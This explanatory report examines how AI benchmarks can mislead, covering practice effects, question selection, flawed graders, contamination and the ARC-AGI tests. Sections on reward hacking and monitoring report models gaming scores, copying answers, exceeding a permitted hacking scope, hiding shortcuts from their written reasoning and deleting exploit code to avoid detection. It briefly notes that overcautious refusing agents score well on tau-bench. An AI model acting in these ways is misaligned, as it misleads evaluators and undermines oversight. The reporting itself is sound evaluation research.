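Some models get more of this practice than others, and outsiders cannot remove it from a finished model, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model more. They first compared 56 models, adjusting for the computation used to train each. Models trained from November 2023 onward led older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same relevant material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the extra training, and some rose from the level of random guessing to respectable scores.

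The results suggest that real differences between the models remained after the extra practice. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, and the researchers' formula, based mainly on computation, fitted the scores better than before (it explained 99 percent of the variation on MMLU, up from 94). The researchers also tested the method where they knew practice was the only difference, by comparing older models given practice with the same models without it. The practised versions led by 9 and 22 points, much as the newer models had. Further practice for both versions reduced these leads to less than one point.

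Practice could still have worked by exposing the newer models to the actual test questions. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles). The standard scoring takes the answer that the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this scoring, but a large lead appeared when the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Memorised questions should have helped under either format, so the newer models had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, which is a real skill but not knowledge of science.

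On these two benchmarks, most of the apparent progress at a given level of computation came from preparation. Newer models still had an advantage after the adjustment because developers also train them with much more computation.

Unequal preparation should also make benchmarks rank models differently, since one developer may have trained its model for a medical exam and another for maths. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of every model for every benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and compared the rankings before and after. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which (ignoring ties) is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that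 two benchmarks ordered about 76 percent of model pairs the same way before the training and about 88 percent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84 between the two maths tests, and from 0.59 to 0.77 between maths and medical tests.

These results suggest that some of the conflict between benchmarks comes from differences in preparation rather than ability. However, none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and most of the tests were multiple choice. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, and the method may work badly in just these cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of a model's potential and recommend ordinary testing to find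 out how a model performs as delivered.

The choice of practice material can itself distort the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave the same maths model 1,000 practice examples from different sources and found that its accuracy on one test varied by more than 16 percent depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model trains on that example, then attempts the test questions repeatedly, without being given the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Models trained this way on half of a test did almost equally well on the other half, so the method doesn't seem to tune a model to individual questions.

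Wang and Heckel applied the procedure to a 7-billion-parameter maths model and to several versions that other teams had trained further to improve their reasoning. These versions led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared once all the models had gone through the procedure. One version, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its advantage. In clinical diagnosis, a direct test would instead have missed most of what models without specialised preparation could do. They did poorly at first but reached an accuracy comparable to that of doctors after the same procedure.

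Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but rewarding the most common answer may do more than familiarise a model with the task. If a model answers a question correctly in six attempts out of ten and gives various wrong answers in the other four, its most common answer is the right one, so this training teaches it to give that answer nearly every time. Whether this reveals an ability or adds to it depends on whether dependability is part of the ability, as an employer would surely think it is.

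### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of dependability, Humanity's First Exam, on November 24, 2026. Its questions are easy for most people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started from social media posts showing models' silly mistakes. They used these to list elementary skills, then wrote new questions for each one. A question had to test a single skill, be simple and relatable, and make a model's failure look absurd. The researchers gave each question four times to each of five models current in the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. For each of these "seed" questions in the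 final exam, they added three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic.

The exam has 136 such families of four, or 544 prompts, covering 20 skills. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 families include images, 57 are text only, and 432 of the prompts are private. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers tested 18 models, giving each prompt six times without web search or code.

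They scored both single answers (pass@1) and whole families of four prompts. Family pass@4 gives credit for a family that the model solves at least once, while family pass^4 requires correct answers to all four prompts in all four attempts, or 16 correct answers. The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on pass@1 and 100 percent on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8 percent on family pass^4 (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). Family pass@4 is almost useless for comparing models because it ranged only from 98.5 to 100 percent among twelve representative ones, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

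The fall from about 97 to 85.8 percent is smaller than independent errors would produce. If a model is right 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers is 0.98^16, about 72 percent. At 96 percent accuracy, it is about 52 percent. Since the top five averaged 85.8 percent, their errors must be concentrated in a few families, while most families contain none.

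For example, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the exam, was right 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70 percent of the families, but it passed 92.4 percent. A model that always failed the same 12 prompts, each in a different family, and no others would also be right 97.8 percent of the time. It would pass 124 of the 136 families, or 91 percent, which is close to Astra's real figure. Other patterns fit about as well, such as failing 24 prompts half of the time, two in each of 12 families.

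The error analysis by Kelly and colleagues partly supports this. Across the models, 73 percent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects, although only 58 percent of the prompts have images. The models therefore erred at least about twice as often on prompts with images as on text prompts. Extra reasoning also helped far less with images than with text. But a weakness in vision is too broad to explain the bunching. If Astra erred at random but twice as often on images, it would still pass only about 70 percent of the families. The errors must be concentrated on particular prompts or families within each type.

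Repeated trials on another test gave a similar result. Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos Preview five times on each problem in a bioinformatics test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that on problems human experts could solve, the model nearly always got all five attempts right or all five wrong. When it solved a problem that had defeated the experts, it typically did so in only one or two of the five attempts. A single run would therefore be a fair guide to the model's ability only on the problems experts could solve.

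Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most tasks with many steps if its errors add up. At 97 percent accuracy per step, with independent errors, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under half. If the errors bunch in certain tasks, the model will complete more tasks overall than this calculation predicts, but it will fail those tasks almost every time, and retrying them will not help.

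Human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The closest comparison is with the models' pass@1, on which the top five models did better than the raters. The human 90.8 percent is not comparable with the models' 85.8 percent, because the models' figure requires 16 correct answers and the human figure requires only one. A person with 90.8 percent accuracy and independent errors would get 16 in a row right only 21 percent of the time, though people's errors probably cluster too, which would make the real figure higher. The exam is good evidence that leading models have odd, persistent blind spots, but not that they are less dependable than people on its questions.

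### Choosing questions because models fail them

Exam results also don't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong, because the exam's makers selected questions that had caused errors. Suppose they had selected 100 of 1,000 everyday questions this way. A model that fails 3 of those 100 and none of the other 900 has an error rate of 3 percent on the exam but 0.3 percent across all 1,000 everyday questions.

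Some questions will have passed the filter by luck. Even if all five models answer a question correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 independent attempts, four per model, is about 18 percent. The questions were also selected for correct human answers. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly, so questions that many people get wrong are missing. Both choices favour people over models, which makes the models' lead on single attempts more impressive.

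The same problem affects a much harder test with a similar name. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in January 2025, consists of 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, took the models' low accuracy as a sign of a significant gap between them and human experts. The best score at launch was 8.3 percent, by OpenAI's o1, while experts score around 90 percent in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). But the organisers had tried every submitted question on AI models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. A teacher who removes every question that a pupil can answer should not be surprised when the pupil fails the exam. (This kind of filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong official answer, since a model that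 answers them correctly appears to have failed.)

Comparisons over time are more informative, but they do not avoid the problem entirely. Live Science reports that the top score had reached 48.4 percent by February 2026, and LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* later listed 64.7 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the early rise may have come from testing models that had not been used to filter the questions, since different models fail on different questions. Public questions can also leak into training data, so the organisers keep a private set to check for overfitting. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own or that it is AGI.

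If a test's makers keep replacing solved questions with unsolved ones, the test can fail to detect AGI, because it will always contain failures, however rare they have become elsewhere. Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, to keep Humanity's First Exam up to date. It would help to know how many questions people try before they find one. For Humanity's Last Exam, Live Science reports more than 70,000 attempts and about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. The models of that time therefore failed on fewer than one in five attempts, even though contributors were trying to defeat them. That rate is a better indication of their ability than a score of 8.3 percent on the questions that remained.

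## Audits of benchmarks and of the scores developers publish

To check whether the grading software works and whether the developer published a typical score, auditors read the tests, examine records of what models did on them, and compare published figures with independent ones. Experiments with changed questions do not answer either question. Finding a flaw that could make scores wrong is much easier than establishing that a particular score was wrong.

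### How well benchmarks support their claims

*Measuring what Matters*, a review led by University of Oxford researchers, covered 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded each paper's definition of the ability being tested, method of choosing questions, scoring method and justification for its conclusions. About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability, but the experts considered 48 percent of those definitions contested. Only 53 percent offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

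Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a small lead reflects a real difference. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 80 percent has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of two points may well be due to chance.

At least 27 percent of the benchmarks included questions that the researchers had picked because they were easy to obtain, which can unintentionally narrow a test. For example, many benchmarks borrow problems from school mathematics competitions that don't allow calculators. The problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle large numbers.

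The review shows that many benchmarks lack a justification, but it doesn't show that they measure the wrong thing. It describes GSM8K as generally valid for grade-school maths and mainly criticises its use as a test of logical reasoning. The experts' judgements were somewhat subjective. When two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review.

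### Flaws that raise scores and flaws that lower them

Agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, are easier to get wrong than question-and-answer tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular ones. They checked whether completing the tasks requires the ability being tested, and whether the scoring correctly identifies completed tasks. Seven benchmarks had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

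One of the ten, τ-bench, simulates customer service. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent would look up the rules and refuse, leaving the bookings as they were. But the scoring only checks that the bookings are unchanged, so a program that sent empty replies scored 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

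OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer software, by contrast underestimated what agents could do. Thirteen of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Zhu and colleagues calculated that this lowered the best open agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

The flaw in τ-bench could contribute to a false alarm about general intelligence, and the flaw in OSWorld could contribute to general intelligence going unnoticed. Averaging the two benchmarks would not cancel the errors, because their size depends on the agent. An overcautious agent that refuses most requests gains a lot from τ-bench's scoring, while a weak agent loses little on OSWorld because it would have failed the broken tasks anyway.

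### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such flaws. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

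The most quoted figure from this announcement is that 59.4 percent of the audited problems were flawed. OpenAI audited only the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and they found serious flaws in 82, or 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. The other 362 problems may also contain flaws, though probably fewer of the same kind, since o3 solved them reliably.

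The flaws mostly caused the tests to reject correct repairs. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem report did not, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the report had not mentioned. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the flaws as letting incorrect solutions pass, which would inflate scores, but the flaws that OpenAI found make scores understate ability.

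The 82 flawed problems also put a rough ceiling on honest scores. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer would score about 83.6 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. A model that scored 95 percent would probably have seen the answers.

OpenAI found signs that models had seen some answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the problem report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text in some cases.

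This is good evidence of contamination, but it does not show how much contamination raised each model's score. If all 31 of those GPT-5.2 solutions came from contamination, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, also labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

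### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could get top scores on well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100 percent on five of eight benchmarks, roughly 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on GAIA (a test for general-purpose assistants) and 73 percent on OSWorld.

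The underlying weakness is poor separation between the agent and the grader. An agent needs to open files, run programs and sometimes browse the web. If the grading software runs in the same place, the agent may be able to influence the results. In other cases, the agent can reach the correct answers. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar fault in 2025 in SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, where an agent could score 100 percent without completing any tasks.

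The Berkeley team then built a tool to search for such weaknesses automatically. Wang and colleagues applied it to ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. The tool ran each benchmark in the official way, using only the information and actions available to a model during the test, and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. One of the nine was SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable after a round of repairs because the problem was in its basic design.

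These audits show that a nearly perfect score on such a benchmark is not enough evidence of ability. They do not show how any commercial model earned its score, because the researchers built their programs specifically to avoid doing the tasks. To find out whether a model's score was faked, auditors have to examine what the model did.

### How often models exploit the scoring

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In a clear case described by Wang and colleagues, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 announced a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's stored history. Excluding those answers lowers the score to about 61 percent, although the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

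In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent of its runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. According to Buntz, the rate reached 100 percent on some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked. The rate depends so much on the test that a single overall figure for a model means little.

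In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, the widest survey of real runs covered here. They asked whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the model used it, and whether the model received credit as a result. They counted a score as misleading only if it included credit that did not reflect the intended ability. For example, they did not count a run as misleading if the model opened a file containing answers but did not use them.

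The rate of misleading scores ranged from zero to 67 percent. It was highest on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where two models passed 494 of 960 attempts. The audit found a misleading score in 331 of those passes (67 percent), usually because the model had found the paper the question was based on and copied the solution. Excluding those passes lowers the pass rate from 51 percent to 17 percent. The models could perhaps have solved some of the excluded questions unaided. But the automated judge probably also overlooked some misleading scores, since it missed 9 of 38 copied answers in a set that people had also checked.

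Looking up a paper isn't necessarily cheating. An employer might prefer an assistant to find the solution in the literature rather than derive it. The score is misleading only as evidence that the model can work out the solution by itself, which is what the benchmark was meant to test. A score can also mislead when the model isn't trying to exploit anything. For example, another benchmark in the survey gave full credit for an empty submission.

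Shao and colleagues warn against treating their rates as typical of each benchmark. For five benchmarks, they audited only runs that already looked suspicious. Four of the five test sets with no misleading scores were internal, and several of the researchers work at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Private questions may be harder to look up, but an outside audit would be more convincing.

The Berkeley and Tencent studies share four benchmarks, so the cheating that was possible can be compared with the cheating that occurred. The Berkeley tool could pass nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench without solving them. Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 22, 11, 10 and 8 percent of the real runs they sampled from these benchmarks, even though three of the four samples consisted of suspicious runs. All the cases they found in SWE-bench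 Verified involved access to the answers, not interference with the grading. Models thus exploited these tests much less than they could have, but often enough to change a close ranking.

Newer models may behave better. The launch page for OpenAI's 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 percent of the time when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This misbehaviour is related to cheating on benchmarks but isn't the same, and OpenAI ran the test itself, so the result doesn't establish that Astra achieved all its benchmark scores without cheating.

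### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Auditors can sometimes spot reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this method can become unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

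Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a great improvement in honesty. The count was a proxy for good behaviour, and the penalty gave the model a way to lower it by not mentioning shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It was a single accidental run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

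Records of a model's actions, such as which files it opened, are harder to disguise, and Shao and colleagues required evidence of this kind. A capable model can still tamper with these records. Wang and colleagues cite a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted its exploit code to avoid detection. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative as they improve. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers ask the model to evade monitoring.

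### The best of 27

Selective reporting can also inflate a published score, even when the test is sound and the model answers it legitimately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

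Suppose all 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. Each version has about a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46 percent. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors above its true level. On a 500-question test where each version's true level is 80 percent, the developer could therefore expect to publish a score of about 83.6 percent. On a second test, the winning version would score 80 percent on average.

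The calculation assumes that the chance errors are independent. If all the versions answer the same questions, their errors are correlated, and the expected gain falls to 2.0 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.75, the gain is one standard error. If the versions differ in ability, some of the winner's lead is real, as in the earlier example of a company that picks the best of forty models.

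The gain from luck also shrinks as the test gets longer. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent is about 0.9 percentage points, so the best of 27 equal versions would appear to win about 52 percent of its comparisons. That margin is enough to overtake a close rival but far too small to make an ordinary model look generally intelligent. New votes after the release reduce the error further. Private testing can have a more lasting effect if developers use it to learn what voters like, such as a friendlier tone.

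Developers can also make a new model look better by choosing which earlier models to compare it with. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that Google's safety report compares Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Even if each figure is accurate, changing the baseline makes the improvement look more consistent than it was.

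### GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

OpenAI released its launch figures for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and revised some of them within hours. According to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), which summarises reporting by Fortune, an archived copy from 2:23 p.m. gave a rate of 4.2 percent for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true). By 5:20 p.m. the rate was 2 percent, and four other figures had changed. Some revisions favoured Astra, and some lowered the scores of models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI later restored the 4.2 percent figure.

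OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimate of how the model performs for users. An engineer at Snorkel AI, a company that works on benchmarks, told Fortune that changes in the last hours before a release are not unusual. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, instead blamed "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests with slightly different prompts, software or computing power to get the highest score.

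The revisions alone don't show which account is right. A change from 4.2 to 2 percent is within the variation that OpenAI describes, even though it halves the reported rate. The return to 4.2 percent suggests that OpenAI did not keep the most flattering number, at least in this case. To establish benchmaxxing, outsiders would need a list of all the runs and OpenAI's rule for choosing among them.

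The launch page does disclose part of that rule. OpenAI states that each score is the highest at any effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. If five settings were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the highest score would add about 1.2 standard errors. The page also discloses differences in test conditions. In one coding test, for example, Astra received an additional instruction to write clean code that followed the project's conventions. OpenAI says that it did not optimise this instruction for the test. (Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, also depended heavily on the harness.)

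Some of OpenAI's figures only seem to contradict independent ones. Live Science contrasts the hallucination rate of 4.2 percent that OpenAI reported with the 51 percent found by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but the two numbers appear to measure different things. OpenAI describes an evaluation of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 10 has a rate of 50 percent on this measure. Both tests found an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 12.2 percent in OpenAI's test and 92 percent in Artificial Analysis's.

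The more important disagreement is over OpenAI's claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. Vals AI, another independent tester, did not find a major advance either, according to LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

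OpenAI published this result in its launch table, which lists the index at 61.2 for Astra, 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, but did not explain on the page why the score barely changed. The same table shows large gains on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, Astra scored 57.9 percent and Sol 37.3 percent. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications, Astra scored 41.4 percent and Sol 18.1 percent.

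All these numbers can be correct if Astra improved greatly on some tasks and got worse on others. Live Science reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests Astra did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra scored two points higher than Sol on a separate index of coding tests while using a third of the tokens, a gain in efficiency that the main index does not count. A large rise in general ability should have raised the average across varied tests, so the flat score on the main index is evidence that the advance over Sol was uneven. This comparison does not show whether either model is AGI, because it only measures the difference between them.

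OpenAI also ran a test that helps to separate real improvement from prior exposure. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 78.5 percent. Because the models might have learned about these vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on it and Sol 5.5 percent. The new problems may be harder, so the drop in Astra's score does not measure how much it had memorised. But Astra's large lead on the new version is good evidence that it had become better at this kind of work.

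## Unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

One response to contamination and practice is to set problems that nobody could have prepared for. A system that has never seen a problem's rule has to work it out during the test, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. In 2019 Chollet published a collection of such problems called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI. In September 2026 a model scored 99.9 percent on the third version.

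### Coloured grids with hidden rules

Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. A simple rule might be to keep the largest shape and delete the others. The test taker then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains why preparation should not help. Every task follows a different rule, so remembered answers to other tasks are useless. The rules rely only on concepts that children acquire before about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting, so a system can't fail for lack of schooling. Official scores come from private tasks. Two people who tried those in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent.

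Computers did much worse for years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20 percent with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. Ordinary language models stayed poor at the puzzles even as they grew. In the 2024 competition, the best entry scored 53.5 percent by training its model further during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with far more computation. The foundation considers o3's result the first clear sign of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge) in a leading AI system.

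A good score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general ability. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million parameters that solves 45 percent of the tasks. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no prior training, learns from one puzzle at a time and solves 20 percent. Neither could answer a question about history or write a letter. The o3 result was more informative mainly because o3 could also do many other things.

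### Practice on lookalike puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but combined several rules or steps in each task. People needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. At the end of 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent. A harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent by having the model revise its solutions repeatedly, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per task. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. Neither test separates the leading models any longer.

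Chollet and colleagues argue that a new form of contamination helped, one that doesn't require the private tasks to leak. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private task may closely resemble something the model has practised, even if its exact rule is new.

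Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the testers' instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, as they do in ARC. If it had matched the ten colours to the ten numbers at random, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. Its training data therefore very probably included a lot of ARC material. That exposure could be legitimate, because the foundation publishes hundreds of tasks for people to train on. Chollet and colleagues do not know whether developers deliberately targeted the test, or how much the exposure raised scores.

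### Games without instructions

The foundation responded with a different kind of test. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that test takers can learn only by playing. Of these, 25 are public and meant for demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation keeps them secret but tests commercial models on them through the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and used in a competition.

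A game starts with a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, click on cells, or do both. Nobody tells the player what these actions do, what the objects are, or how to win. After each action, the player sees the new picture and can take as long as necessary before acting again. In the public game FT09, for example, the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026).

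The first level is an easy introduction. Later levels combine new mechanics with earlier ones, so a player who passes a level by luck usually gets stuck soon afterwards. The designers checked that a million random actions would not win any level after the first. They also avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", which a model could have learned from its training data.

To check that the games differed, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them. If that program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar. They also made the private games harder than the public ones and built them around mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public games would help less.

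### Counting actions

In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries mostly explored as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. A test that counted only completed levels would reward this kind of search. ARC-AGI-3 therefore also counts actions, compares them with the number that people needed, and squares the ratio:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

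A system that uses as many actions as the baseline gets 100 percent for the level. It gets 25 percent if it uses twice as many and 1 percent if it uses ten times as many. Thinking and calculation don't count as actions.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level on their first try. When four people finish, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* uses the third-best result. The foundation originally used the second-best result, but found that one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard.

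Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A player who completes only the first four at exactly the baseline scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or about 48 percent. The overall score is the average over all games. A system can earn slightly more than 100 percent on a level by beating the baseline, but this cannot make up for levels it did not complete.

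To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. According to the technical report, the effect on scores is negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4 percent. But a model stopped on level 2 never reaches level 3, where it might have done better with what it had learned, so a model that starts slowly could lose more. The human testers had a time limit instead.

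### How people can solve every game and average 48 percent

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, according to its technical report. They spent 90 minutes playing games they had not seen before, without instructions. The foundation paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed it.

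When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that each game had at least two people who could solve it. It does not mean that any one person solved them all, or that a typical person could. If only one person in five can complete a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten testers complete it is still about 62 percent.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers completed 145 of 342 plays (42 percent) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tested r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who tested bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded plays that the average tester would have scored 48 percent. This score is consistent with the lower completion rate because unfinished plays earn some points for the levels completed.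 Many finished plays lose points, however, because about half of the people who complete a level need more actions than the median.

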